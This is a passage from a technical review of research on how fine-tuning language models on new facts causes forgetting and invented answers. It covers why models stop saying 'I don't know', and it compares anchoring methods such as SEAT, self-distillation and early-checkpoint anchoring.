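Kaplan and colleagues' results are evidence against attention as the main cause of forgetting. Their identifiers and name-like places were both new to the model and appeared in the same question with the same countries, but only the name-like places caused much forgetting. Familiar facts in the training data may have helped keep attention on the names, although they would have been far outnumbered by a million new ones.

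They also trained only some of the weights of the smaller Qwen model. Attention weights determine which tokens contribute. The feed-forward layers process each token separately and appear to hold much of the factual knowledge. The table shows the results on their mix of known and new facts, except in the last row, which leaves out the new facts.

| Weights trained | New facts learned | Accuracy on known facts outside the training data |
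|---|---|---|
| All | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| All, without new facts | n/a | 95.8% |

Forgetting was just as severe with the attention weights frozen, so it does not require the change to those weights that Ghosal and colleagues describe. Attention patterns can still shift when those weights are frozen, because the layers in between pass different inputs to the attention layers.

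All of this evidence is about forgetting. The two explanations predict different answers about similar facts the model wasn't taught, so an experiment using facts about the company's employees could distinguish between them.

| Change to the experiment | Prediction if similar keys are the cause | Prediction if the question's form is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about a name closer to a taught one | More confidence, more often in the taught person's city | Little change |
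| Swap the home cities of two taught employees | Answers about people with similar names swap too | No change, since each city is as common as before |
| Teach the facts under random identifiers, then ask about ordinary names | Little overconfidence | About as much overconfidence |
| Reword the question but keep the name | Similar names still attract each other's cities | The favoured answer weakens for every name |

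The swap is the most informative of these because it leaves the names, the questions and the frequency of every answer unchanged. Ren and Sutherland's formula is compatible with either outcome. To test the formula, one could compute K for each pair of taught and untaught employees before training, then check whether it predicts whose probabilities change. If the model had learned a general habit of answering, the subject of the next section, it would abstain less on all the questions alike.

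In the experiment by Zucchet and colleagues, the model's loss on people it had not seen in training rose above the no-knowledge baseline. A model that relied only on the form of the sentence would have stayed at that baseline, so the rise suggests that the names were influencing the answers. In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, a model trained on very few facts repeated "Alençon" in reply to questions about many different subjects, which suggests that it was relying on the form of the question. With a hundred taught facts, the model had mostly stopped repeating itself but had not gone back to refusing. Reliance on the form of the question may therefore give way to interference between names as the training set grows, but the counts do not show whether the invented answers came from taught facts about similar subjects.

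## Why does the model answer instead of saying it does not know?

Interference between names can explain why a model favours Paris when asked about Clara Lindgren, but not why it names a city instead of saying "I don't know". A model trained to abstain may initially give that reply most of the probability. Fine-tuning must somehow make it less probable than a guessed city.

There are two main explanations. The first is that every fine-tuning example gives a definite answer, so the model learns to give one even when it doesn't know the fact. The second is that the base model's internal activity differs between familiar and unfamiliar names, and fine-tuning blurs this difference. The two explanations call for different fixes, because a model that has only learned to answer still has the information it needs to abstain, but blurring the difference removes some of that information.

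### How training examples reduce refusals

Suppose the base model gives "I don't know" a probability of 0.90 when asked where an employee lives, and gives each of ten cities 0.01. Fine-tuning then takes one step, with a learning rate of 1, on ten employees, one living in each city. Each example raises the logit of its own city by 0.99 and lowers the logit of "I don't know" by 0.90 and the logits of the other nine cities by 0.01 each.

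If an untaught employee's key has an overlap of 0.5 with each of the ten taught keys, each city's logit rises by only 0.45, because one example raises it and nine lower it slightly. The logit of "I don't know" falls by 4.5, because all ten examples lower it. The probability of "I don't know" drops from 0.90 to 0.06, and the probability of each city rises to 0.094.

The model in this illustration has almost stopped abstaining, but it is not overconfident about any city. Its probability of 0.094 for each city is close to the ideal 0.10 if the cities are equally common. A user would still see a definite answer. The overlap could also come entirely from the wording of the question, and the model would then stop abstaining for every name.

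Fine-tuning on an answer pushes the model away from saying "I don't know", in proportion to the probability the model gives that reply. If the base model already knows the answer and gives "I don't know" a probability of only 0.01, the push is ninety times weaker than it would be at 0.9. New facts should therefore reduce "I don't know" replies more than familiar facts do, unless the examples also change the form of the replies, for instance from full sentences to single words.

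### The blind guess

*A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (2024) describes the danger in terms of learned behaviour: fine-tuning on new knowledge can teach a model to fabricate. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, propose a more specific version. When a model can't connect a training question with its answer, it can still lower its loss by learning which answers such questions tend to have. The best it can do is a "blind guess", the single distribution P that minimises the total loss over the unfamiliar examples:

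blind guess = the P that minimises Σ loss(P, answerᵢ).

In ordinary fine-tuning, the blind guess gives each answer a probability equal to its share among the unfamiliar examples. For the twenty employees, Paris gets 0.60, and "I don't know" gets zero because none of the examples contains that reply.

Kang and colleagues hypothesise that when a model meets an unfamiliar question, it falls back on the guess it learned to make for unfamiliar questions during fine-tuning. They tested this by fine-tuning two copies of Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. For the first model, the correct answers were spread evenly over the letters A to D. For the second, the answers to familiar questions were also spread evenly, but half the unfamiliar questions had the answer B and the other half C. As the test questions became less familiar, the first model's probabilities approached an even spread over the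 four letters, while the second model's approached an even split between B and C.

A second experiment, with TriviaQA questions, directly concerns whether a model says it does not know. The experiment measured how unfamiliar a question was by counting the wrong answers among twelve sampled from the model before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning then used three versions of the data.

| Answers in the training data | Replies as test questions become less familiar |
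|---|---|
| The correct answer to every question | More and more wrong answers |
| "I don't know" for unfamiliar questions, the correct answer for the rest | More and more "I don't know" |
| As many "I don't know" replies as in the second version, but placed at random | No change |

The effect therefore came from pairing the refusals with unfamiliar questions, not from the number of refusals. The second model could learn this pairing only because its internal activity already differed between familiar and unfamiliar questions.

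Training with rewards instead of example answers gave the same pattern. A correct answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3, so guessing at random among four options scored 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 on average. The model guessed on unfamiliar questions when abstaining also lost 3 points, but abstained when doing so scored 0.

The model couldn't answer the least familiar test questions even before fine-tuning, so the results for them concern spillover, not forgetting. But Kang and colleagues used a version of Llama 2 that had only been pretrained and had not learned to abstain, so their experiments show how fine-tuning sets the reply to an unfamiliar question but don't show how it removes a learned habit of saying "I don't know".

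Zucchet and colleagues found that a model's loss on people it has never seen rises above the no-knowledge baseline. Blind guessing can explain why the model answers at all, but the rise in loss needs another explanation, such as interference between names.

### Features for known and unknown names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for the signal that separates familiar names from unfamiliar ones. They studied the 2-billion-weight and 9-billion-weight versions of Gemma 2, an open Google model. They used sparse autoencoders, which represent a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Each feature is a direction in the space of possible activity, and many correspond to a recognisable property of the text.

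The researchers asked the model about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They then compared how often each feature was active on known and unknown entities. One feature was active mostly on known entities of all four types, such as LeBron James and the film "12 Angry Men". Another was active mostly on unknown ones, such as "Wilson Brown" and "20 Angry Men". The features that separated the two groups best were in the middle layers.

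To find out whether these features influence refusals, Ferrando and colleagues added a feature's direction d to the internal activity x at the name and after the question:

x′ = x + αd.

In the chat version of the smaller Gemma 2, adding the unknown-entity direction made the model refuse almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities, as well as a question about a well-known basketball player. Adding the known-entity direction slightly reduced refusals, and in one example the model invented details about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist. The added vectors were about twice as long as the original activity, so these tests show what the directions can do more clearly than what they normally do. Refusals also fell sharply when the weights were changed so that no part of the model could write in the unknown-entity direction, which suggests that the model normally uses it. The effects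 were weaker in the larger Gemma 2.

The features came from the pretrained version of Gemma 2, before any chat training, yet they controlled refusals in the chat version. Chat training had apparently linked these existing features to refusing. Later fine-tuning could therefore stop the model from refusing either by damaging the features or by breaking that link.

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) reports a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. The mechanism determines whether the model answers a factual question or says it does not know, and the model can invent an answer when it misfires. *Entity Recognition Feature Steering in Gemma 2 2B* summarises the finding by saying that the model refuses by default and that features for known entities suppress the refusal. Anthropic's method, which *Circuit Tracing* explains, follows the computation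 through a "replacement model", in which more interpretable components approximate parts of the original, so the accuracy of the account depends on how close that approximation is.

Fine-tuning a model on Clara Lindqvist's home city should make her name activate the known-entity features. If the signal is damaged, Clara Lindgren's name now activates them too, because the two names overlap, and the features suppress the refusal, so the model makes up a city. If the model has instead learned to answer, Lindgren's name still registers as unfamiliar, but refusing is no longer the default. Neither Anthropic's study nor that of Ferrando and colleagues compared a model before and after fine-tuning on new facts, so neither shows which of these happens.

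An undamaged signal would not prevent every invented answer, because a model can recognise an entity without having learned a particular fact about it. In *Entity Recognition Feature Steering in Gemma 2 2B*, for example, the model confidently places the Eiffel Tower in Dubai when the question is in Arabic. Similarly, a model that has learned where Clara Lindqvist lives might recognise her name and then make up her birthday.

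### When the signal is too weak

A model can also answer although its internal activity indicates that it shouldn't. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied this in ten open models with 3 to 14 billion weights, all trained to follow instructions. For each question, they computed a margin just before the model produced its first token:

Δ = highest logit of a token that begins an answer − highest logit of a token that begins an admission of ignorance.

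A positive Δ means the model is likely to answer, and the sign of Δ matched the full reply in 97.6% of cases. The unanswerable test questions either had no definite answer or came with passages that lacked the necessary information. On average, a randomly chosen answerable question had a higher Δ than a randomly chosen unanswerable one 81% of the time. The models' activity therefore contained information about which questions they could answer, but Δ was still positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions.

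Δ is approximately the sum of contributions from the model's attention heads (the separate units that carry out attention) and its feed-forward layers. Nguyen and colleagues attached an adjustable gate to each component and trained the gates to raise Δ for answerable questions and lower it for unanswerable ones. The training also pushed all the gates open in one phase and closed in another. The gates that resisted this push identified the components that matter most for the decision, about 5% of the total in a typical model.

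Components that promote answering were more common in the earlier layers. Those that promote abstaining tended to act later, often too weakly to reverse the preference for answering that had built up. Amplifying the abstention components by up to three times lowered the rate of unsupported answers from 29.6% to 19.7%, but raised the rate of needless refusals from 32.0% to 41.5%. Even amplifying them a thousandfold did not eliminate unsupported answers.

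A small classifier given each component's separate contribution was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the sign of Δ at choosing between answering and abstaining. Adding the contributions together therefore loses some of the information about whether a question is answerable.

This study didn't compare models before and after fine-tuning either, and its unanswerable questions differ from questions about an ordinary employee the model was never taught about. But its models often answered even when the signal was present, so a model that stops abstaining has not necessarily lost the signal, and the change in behavior is poor evidence that it has. Fine-tuning could make a model answer more often while leaving the signal in place.

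Δ can also help compare the two explanations. Suppose it averages +6 for known facts and −3 for unknown ones before fine-tuning. If the model learns to answer everything, both averages might rise by 5, to +11 and +2. The model would then never abstain, but Δ would still separate the two groups as well as before. If both averages ended up near +6, Δ would no longer separate them. The signal could be damaged, or it could be intact but no longer affect the output.

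### Activation plots before and after fine-tuning

Shen and colleagues looked for damage to the signal in models fine-tuned on new facts. They recorded the final-layer activity of Llama 3 8B Instruct at the last token of each question. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most, to the activity from their questions about imaginary things, and plotted the activity from other questions along those directions.

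Before fine-tuning, questions about well-known facts, such as who wrote *Romeo and Juliet*, were clearly separate from questions about the invented contracts and authors. After full fine-tuning on the contracts, all three groups overlapped. LoRA reduced the separation in a similar way. The contracts should group with the well-known facts after training, since the model has learned them. But the invented authors were not in the training data, so their overlap with the well-known facts is consistent with damage to the signal that separates what the model knows from what it does not.

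Learned behaviour could produce the same plot. Activity in the final layer largely reflects the token the model is about to produce, so it should differ between questions the model is about to refuse and questions it is about to answer. If the model is about to answer all of them, much of that difference should disappear. The overlap could therefore result from the model no longer abstaining, rather than cause it. A plot along a few directions can also miss differences in the thousands of others. And the groups differ in subject and wording, so part of the original separation may have had nothing to do with whether the model knows the answers.

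*Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* reports that a model's internal activity still indicates whether a question is answerable after fine-tuning. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions, and then trained simple classifiers to detect answerability from the model's internal activity. The classifiers worked well at every layer. Classifiers trained on the base model's activity also worked on the fine-tuned model without retraining, so fine-tuning had left the signal largely intact. Only 60 steps of training on examples that included refusals restored much of the abstention lost in fine-tuning.

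The two studies may both be right, because a classifier trained with labels can find a difference that a plot does not show. But their fine-tuning data also differed, since HotpotQA is not restricted to facts that are new to the model. The classifiers were tested on questions with false premises, which may be easier to detect than an unfamiliar name. The HotpotQA model also still refused one set of questions without known answers 50 percentage points more often than answerable ones, whereas the fully fine-tuned models of Shen and colleagues stopped abstaining altogether. The quick recovery is also consistent with an intact signal, but it is weaker evidence, because 60 training steps may be enough to teach a model new refusals if ten examples can remove its old ones.

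### A bound on lost abstention

Shen and colleagues also link abstention to shifts in internal activity with a mathematical argument. Let h be the final activity for a question, and let W be the matrix that converts it into logits. The score S measures, from 0 to 1, how strongly the logits favour abstaining, and A is its average over questions the model should decline. Primed symbols denote values after fine-tuning.

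The argument assumes that S is smooth, meaning that it changes by at most L for each unit of change in the logits. For any one question, then,

|S(Wh′) − S(Wh)| ≤ L × ‖Wh′ − Wh‖ ≤ L × ‖W‖ × ‖h′ − h‖,

where ‖h′ − h‖ is the distance the activity has moved and ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. Averaging over the questions gives

|A′ − A| ≤ L × ‖W‖ × (average of ‖h′ − h‖).

If L × ‖W‖ is 0.05, for example, a large loss of abstention requires a large shift in activity. For abstention to fall from 0.95 to 0, the activity must have moved by at least 0.95 / 0.05 = 19 units on average.

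A large shift in final activity does not imply a large change in how often the model abstains. With an average shift of 30 units, the bound allows any change in abstention, including none. For example, a model fine-tuned to reply in French would have very different final activity on every question, but it could abstain exactly as often as before.

The bound also does not identify what causes a loss of abstention. With W fixed, the logits depend only on the final activity h, so behaviour can change only if h changes. A learned habit of answering and a damaged signal would both satisfy the bound. The bound assumes that W stays fixed, but full fine-tuning normally changes W too, so abstention could change even if h did not. Shen and colleagues call the bound "intentionally modest" and use it to motivate a training method that limits changes in h.

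### Experiments that could decide

The most direct test is to fine-tune a model only on facts it already knows, in the same format, and then count its refusals. If the model stops refusing because it has practiced giving short answers, training on familiar facts should have the same effect. If it stops because new facts make it treat unfamiliar names as familiar, most of its refusals should remain. The second result would be harder to interpret, because training also pushes much less against refusing when the model already knows the answer.

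Neither Kang and colleagues nor Shen and colleagues ran this test. The closest result is in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, where the model no longer refused any questions after training on one new and ten familiar facts. This favours the explanation that answering is a learned behaviour, but the new fact was still in the training data.

Another test would be to repeat Ferrando and colleagues' intervention on a model that has stopped abstaining after learning new facts. If adding the unknown-entity direction restores the refusals, the signal can still trigger them, and it is more likely that the signal itself has weakened. If adding it has no effect, but a classifier can still tell familiar names from unfamiliar ones, the signal has survived but no longer triggers refusals. Ferrando and colleagues used the chat model as Google released it, so this test has yet to be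 done.

The explanations also differ on which questions the model should stop abstaining on. A general habit of answering should affect all questions in a similar format, while false familiarity should have the strongest effect on questions about names and contracts that resemble the taught ones. One comparison run by Shen and colleagues suggests that there is an effect specific to similar names and contracts. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct on the contracts while keeping most of its weights fixed, and the model still abstained on 80.6% of the questions about imaginary things. But when they asked about a contract it had not been taught, between Kbyymf SA and Fcgqkv Ltd, it gave the delivery address as "34, Rue Pasteur, Brussels, Belgium" and the warranty period as two years.

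Two hand-picked replies are not enough to establish a difference, and the questions about imaginary things are easier to refuse. A better test would compare how often the same model abstains on a large set of untaught contracts with how often it abstains on equally plain questions about the invented authors. This would show whether the drop in abstention is concentrated near the taught facts.

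## Can training hold the model to its earlier uncertainty?

Whatever makes a fine-tuned model stop abstaining, its replies before fine-tuning were often right. The base model replied that it had no information about the contract between Kbyymf SA and Fcgqkv Ltd, and a developer who teaches it other contracts wants that reply to stay the same. Anchoring is meant to preserve such replies by comparing the probabilities of the model in training with those of a frozen copy of an earlier model. The loss rises as the two sets of probabilities diverge.

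The developer has to choose which earlier model to copy and which questions to compare the two models on. Penalizing differences on the taught questions makes the taught answers harder to learn. A penalty on unrelated text may do little to preserve the model's uncertainty about an untaught contract, because the contract's key probably overlaps far more with the keys of taught contracts than with those of ordinary prose.

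### How SEAT works

Shen and colleagues designed SEAT (sparse entity-aware tuning) with similar but untaught facts in mind. It needs only the base model and the fine-tuning data.

1. Pick a share of the weights at random and freeze them. Freezing 80% gave the best results.
2. Copy each training example and replace its subject with an invented one, leaving the rest of the question alone. "Where does Clara Lindqvist live?" might become "Where does Odra Venn live?"
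3. Train the remaining weights to give the taught answers to the original questions, and to match the base model's probabilities on the altered ones.

For each example, the loss is

loss = −log P_tuned(answer | question) + γ × Σ P_base(y | altered question) × log [P_base(y | altered question) / P_tuned(y | altered question)].

The first term is the ordinary loss on the taught fact. The sum over possible continuations y is the KL divergence from the base model to the tuned one. The number γ sets the penalty's strength, and Shen and colleagues kept it at 1. Training doesn't require a correct answer to the altered question, because the target is whatever the base model would have replied.

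Suppose the base model abstains on the question about Odra Venn with probability 0.9, and fine-tuning has cut this to 0.1. If we lump all definite answers together, the penalty is

0.9 log(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.9) = 1.98 − 0.22 = 1.76 nats.

That is 2.5 times the loss on a taught answer with probability 0.5, so training pushes strongly to restore the abstention. If the probability of abstaining had fallen only to 0.8, the penalty would be 0.04.

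The penalty weights each continuation by the base model's probability for it, so it preserves the probability of abstaining much more strongly than the probabilities of specific answers. Suppose the base model gives "I don't know" a probability of 0.90 and each of ten cities 0.01. If the tuned model keeps "I don't know" at 0.90 but raises Paris to 0.091 and lowers each other city to 0.001, the penalty is only 0.19 nats. A user would see no difference unless the prompt forced the model to name a city.

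Why should a penalty on Odra Venn protect Clara Lindgren, who appears in neither set of questions? The associative memory from earlier gives an answer. Let every pair of names, real or invented, have an overlap of 0.8. Ordinary training on Lindqvist then passes 0.8 of the correction on to Lindgren. If the memory must also leave Venn's answer unchanged, the smallest change that works is

ΔW = (v − Wk)rᵀ / (rᵀk), with r = k − 0.8k′,

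where k is Lindqvist's key and k′ is Venn's. The vector r is the part of Lindqvist's key that Venn's does not share. Lindgren now receives (0.8 − 0.64) / (1 − 0.64), or 0.44 of the correction, and with ten invented names instead of one she receives 0.09. In the example where training raised the logit of Paris by 5, her probability for Paris falls from 0.86 to 0.51 with one invented name and to 0.15 with ten. The invented names force the memory to attach the fact to what is peculiar to Lindqvist. Real training enforces the constraint only softly, so this is the best case.

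### SEAT against the alternatives

Shen and colleagues compared SEAT with full fine-tuning, LoRA, and four methods that might preserve abstention. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for an earlier ability, here abstaining on unknown questions. CLoRA restricts LoRA to changes that should have little effect on existing outputs. R-tuning adds expressions of uncertainty to training answers outside the model's knowledge. Experience replay mixes in questions that were new to the base model, as examples of abstention.

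The table gives the share of the 187 questions about imaginary things on which human judges found a proper abstention.

| Method | Llama, contracts | Llama, authors | Llama, news | Qwen, contracts | Qwen, authors | Qwen, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-tuning | 0.005 | 0.021 | 0.000 | 0.052 | 0.189 | 0.068 |
| EWC | 0.016 | 0.068 | 0.000 | 0.079 | 0.147 | 0.037 |
| CLoRA | 0.047 | 0.162 | 0.000 | 0.209 | 0.246 | 0.267 |
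| Replay | 0.806 | 0.487 | 0.654 | 0.639 | 0.733 | 0.780 |
| SEAT | 0.954 | 0.977 | 0.977 | 1.000 | 0.994 | 1.000 |

Every method learned the taught facts, scoring at least 0.974 on reproducing the training answers. SEAT scored between 0.987 and 1.000, so its abstention did not come from a failure to learn. Replay is the only other competitive method, but it needs a separate set of questions that the model should decline.

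The human scores may slightly overstate SEAT's performance. When asked who would choose the shipping method in the contract between Kbyymf SA and Fcgqkv Ltd, the model explained ordinary business practice and assumed Kbyymf was the seller. The judges accepted this reply, although they had been told to reject vague hedging. A search for set phrases misses unusual refusals but doesn't depend on a judge's opinion. By that measure, Llama trained on contracts scores 0.835 with SEAT and 0.792 with replay, a gap of about eight questions. In the other five columns, SEAT leads by at least 0.14 by phrase search too, so the ranking holds even if the margin on contracts is doubtful.

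SEAT also did well in the harder test by Shen and colleagues, in which models trained on contracts answer questions about the invented authors, and models trained on the authors answer questions about contracts. The judges found that Llama abstained in 94% and 96% of its replies, and Qwen in 91% and 92%. To check that the models had not started abstaining on questions in general, Shen and colleagues also asked about well-known facts, and the models recalled 99.1% of them correctly on average.

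Even this test doesn't cover similar facts that the model was never taught, and the evidence on those is again only two replies. When asked for the delivery address and the warranty period in the contract between Kbyymf SA and Fcgqkv Ltd, the SEAT model replied both times that it had no information about such a contract. The method is meant to produce such replies, but two are too few to estimate how often it does.

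### Which part does the work

On the imaginary questions, adding the penalty to full fine-tuning on the contracts raised Llama's abstention score from zero to 0.630. Freezing weights without the penalty raised it to 0.806, and using both raised it to 0.954. Freezing therefore helps more than the penalty on questions far from the taught facts.

The order may well be reversed near the taught facts. The model that placed the delivery at "34, Rue Pasteur, Brussels, Belgium" had frozen weights and no penalty. Freezing limits how much the whole model changes, whereas the penalty acts on questions that differ from the taught ones only in the name. Confirming this would require running the same ablation on a few hundred untaught contracts.

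The choice of weights to freeze matters surprisingly little once the penalty is in place.

| Weights frozen (80% of the total) | Abstention without the penalty | Abstention with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.806 | 0.954 |
| The smallest | 0.858 | 0.947 |
| The most important for abstaining | 0.905 | 0.941 |

The last row has an advantage, because Shen and colleagues estimated importance on the same imaginary questions they used for the test. The differences within the right-hand column amount to only two or three questions out of 187, so a developer can freeze at random with no measurable loss.

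They also varied the share of frozen weights and measured how far the model's internal activity moved. Freezing more weights reduced the movement on unseen questions. Activity on the taught questions still shifted considerably, including along the direction associated with abstaining, but activity on unseen questions hardly moved along that direction. Abstention generally improved as the frozen share grew, peaking at 80%, so the share needs tuning.

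Shen and colleagues give a proof that freezing weights limits the shift in the model's activity. If M is the mask that zeroes the frozen weights' gradients, then ‖M∇L‖ ≤ ‖∇L‖, so at the same learning rate, the largest possible shift from one step is no larger than in full fine-tuning. But SEAT's learning rate was twice that of full fine-tuning for Llama and three times for Qwen. A random fifth of the weights carries about √0.2, or 45%, of the gradient's length, so the higher rates bring the step to 89% of its full fine-tuning size for Llama and, if Qwen also trained a fifth of its weights, 134% for Qwen. The proof can't explain Qwen's perfect scores. The activity measurements reported for Llama are better evidence that freezing limits the shift.

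Llama kept its general ability after training with SEAT on the contracts. On ten standard tests, which measure forgetting rather than overconfidence, it scored higher than the base model on seven, the same on one and lower on two. The largest drop was from 0.763 to 0.743 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The largest gain was from 0.510 to 0.576 on TriviaQA. That gain can't come from facts in the contracts, because the companies in them are invented, but it may come from practice at giving short answers.

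### An anchor on the training examples

Kaplan and colleagues put the penalty on the training examples themselves. Their method, self-distillation, has two stages. They first train the model for one pass on facts it already knows, so that it learns the question format, and freeze a copy as the teacher. Then they train the model on known and new facts together with the loss

loss = −log P_student(answer | question) + λτ² × KL(teacher ‖ student),

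where the student is the model in training and the KL divergence is an average over the tokens of the example. Before computing it, they divide both models' logits by a temperature τ. They set λ to 1 and τ to 0.5, and a temperature below 1 sharpens both distributions, so the comparison concentrates on the likeliest tokens.

It may seem odd that a model can learn a new fact while the loss penalises it for departing from a teacher that doesn't know it. With τ = 1 the compromise is easy to compute. For a single token, the loss is lowest when

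P_student(y) = (1[y is the taught answer] + λ × P_teacher(y)) / (1 + λ).

If the teacher gives each of ten cities 0.10 and λ is 1, the student ends at 0.55 for Paris and 0.05 for each other city. (With τ = 0.5, Paris ends at about 0.58.) Paris is by far the most likely answer, so an accuracy test counts the fact as learned, but its logit has risen by only 2.4, whereas ordinary training puts no upper limit on it. For an untaught employee with an overlap of 0.8, Paris then gets 0.43 instead of the 0.86 that a rise of 5 gave. That is still far more than the 0.18 that one taught employee justifies.

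Kaplan and colleagues measured forgetting. With self-distillation, the smallest Qwen model's accuracy on known facts outside the training data fell about 2 points from its peak, compared with about 15 under ordinary fine-tuning. The 7- and 8-billion-weight models ended 2 to 3 points below a model trained on known facts alone, instead of 11 to 12. Self-distillation helped even more with facts that the model had known less reliably. In the smallest model, accuracy on "maybe known" facts ended at 58% with self-distillation and 43% without it.

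Penalties on the weights did much worse in the same experiment. The table gives each method at its best setting.

| Method | New facts learned | Accuracy on known facts outside the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Weight decay (shrinking all weights) | 90.9% | 80.4% |
| Penalty for distance from a snapshot's weights | 94.9% | 80.9% |
| EWC | 94.8% | 82.6% |
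| LoRA | 94.8% | 83.4% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |

A stronger EWC penalty raised the last figure to 86.9%, but the model learned only 44.4% of the new facts. Kaplan and colleagues use their associative memory to explain the gap. A weight change has the same size whether or not it disturbs a neighbour's answer, so a penalty on size can't single out the harmful changes, while a penalty on output probabilities acts directly on the outputs, where the interference appears.

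A further test supports this reading. It applied the penalty only to the teacher's 76 most likely tokens at each position, about 0.05% of the vocabulary, which together held more than 90% of the teacher's probability. Forgetting stayed at about 3 points. It was about 10 points when the 76 tokens were chosen at random, no better than with ordinary fine-tuning. The penalty evidently works by preserving the teacher's ranking of plausible tokens.

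When Kaplan and colleagues used the base model as the teacher, the student learned new facts much more slowly and did worst on the known ones, probably because the penalty also slowed its learning of the question format. A teacher saved after one pass through the training data worked best, and later ones were steadily worse because they had already begun to forget.

### Altered neighbours or the training batch

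Both methods penalise changes in the model's output probabilities, but they constrain different answers. SEAT constrains the model's answer about Odra Venn while letting it become certain about Clara Lindqvist. Self-distillation limits the model's certainty about Lindqvist, which also reduces overconfidence about other people because less of the correction carries over to answers about them.

If a model abstains when it is uncertain, a penalty on the taught questions directly conflicts with learning their answers. Suppose the teacher assigns a probability of 0.90 to "I don't know" when asked where Lindqvist lives, and 0.01 to Paris. By the formula above, a student trained with λ = 1 assigns 0.505 to Paris and 0.45 to "I don't know", so it answers Paris by a small margin. With λ = 1.5, it assigns 0.41 to Paris and 0.54 to "I don't know", so it still abstains on the fact it was just taught.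 Kaplan and colleagues saw a milder form of this conflict in their setting, where a λ of 1.5 reduced forgetting further but delayed learning by many passes.

Their teacher avoids most of it, but it has been trained for a whole pass on definite answers to known questions, which may be enough to remove refusals. If so, self-distillation anchors the student to a model that has already stopped abstaining. The forgetting scores would not show this. Their closest category to untaught facts is "weakly known", where accuracy ended at about 13% with self-distillation and 14% without it, so the method gave no visible benefit there.

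SEAT has no such difficulty with format, because it trains the model to give two kinds of reply. The tuned model can answer "941 Tncnje Way" to a taught question and still produce the base model's polite paragraph for an altered one. The evidence so far favours putting the penalty on altered neighbours if a developer is worried about the model inventing contracts, and self-distillation if the worry is that it will forget capitals, though a developer could use both.

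### Freezing the layers that store facts

When fine-tuning is meant to teach a style or a task and the facts in the examples are incidental, Kaplan and colleagues propose the simpler method of training only the attention layers. In the results tabulated earlier, the model trained this way kept nearly all its known facts and learned just 1% of the new ones. It still learned the question format, answering questions about the known facts in its training data with 94.6% accuracy.

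Finer divisions of the weights suggest that how much the model learns determines how much it forgets. Each feed-forward layer contains matrices that expand its input and one that brings the result back down. Training only the latter taught the model 8.6% of the new facts and left accuracy on known ones at 91.8%. Training only the expanding matrices gave 24.2% and 88.3%. Training them all was no better than ordinary fine-tuning. (The account of attention is not quite consistent: an appendix states that training the whole attention block fails to prevent forgetting, whereas the figures for the smallest model show that it succeeds.)

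Selective freezing therefore doesn't help a company that wants the model to learn its records. SEAT's random mask freezes a similar number of weights or more, but leaves some trainable in every part of the network. With this mask, the model learned its 400 contract questions almost perfectly.

Kaplan and colleagues also tried both methods on ordinary instruction data, using 15,000 examples from the public Alpaca dataset. Accuracy on known facts fell 7.4 points from its peak with standard training, 1.7 with self-distillation and 0.9 with attention-only training. A judge model preferred the tuned model's answers to reference answers 50.5%, 52.3% and 47.2% of the time, respectively. The judge comparison used 200 instructions, and results varied by one or two points between runs, so it doesn't show that self-distillation is better than standard training, but self-distillation was clearly no worse.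 As before, the factual scores measure forgetting. Attention-only training still trains the model to answer, so the model might invent a delivery address as readily as any other model.

### Anchoring to an early stage of training

A model in the middle of fine-tuning can be better calibrated than the finished one. On SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, Llama3-8B's accuracy rose from 93.0% early in fine-tuning to 93.4% at the end, while its calibration error rose from 2.8% to 6.3%. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, use the early model as an anchor. They choose it by its results on validation questions and restart training with the loss

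loss = ordinary loss + α × KL(early predictions ‖ current predictions) + β × KL(prototype predictions ‖ current predictions).

The first penalty works like self-distillation without the temperature. The second uses the early model's internal activity. For each answer option, from A to D, Xie and colleagues average the activity over the training questions with that answer to get a "prototype", giving more weight to questions on which the early model was more confident in the right option. The closer a question's activity is to the prototype for A, the more probability the prototype prediction gives to A. If a question falls midway between two prototypes, the prediction is split between their answers, and the penalty discourages the final model from being confident in either one.

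Both weights lie between 0.1 and 0.3, so the penalties limit the model's confidence only slightly, by an amount that depends on the question. With α = 0.2 and no second penalty, if the early model gave the right option a probability of 0.9, the loss is lowest when the trained model gives it 0.98. If the early model gave it 0.5, the loss is lowest at 0.92. Without an anchor, the loss is lowest at 1 in both cases.

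Xie and colleagues trained Llama3-8B with LoRA on three sets of science questions. Two of the sets, ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge, are the easier and harder parts of a collection of school exam questions.

| Test | Calibration error, ordinary | Calibration error, anchored | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, anchored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 17.2% | 3.6% | 81.3% | 80.9% |
| ARC-Easy | 6.5% | 1.7% | 92.8% | 92.7% |
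| SciQ | 6.4% | 2.2% | 93.4% | 93.9% |

On ARC-Challenge, the penalty on early predictions alone brought the error down to 7.5%, and adding the prototypes produced the rest of the reduction. Using both penalties with a later, more accurate model as the anchor left the error at 9.7%. Anchoring also improved calibration on other kinds of questions. For a model trained on ARC-Easy, it cut calibration error from 25.4% to 12.5% on questions about everyday common sense. The same model's error on ARC-Challenge fell from 18.3% to 9.3%, though its accuracy also fell, from 79.8% to 77.6%.

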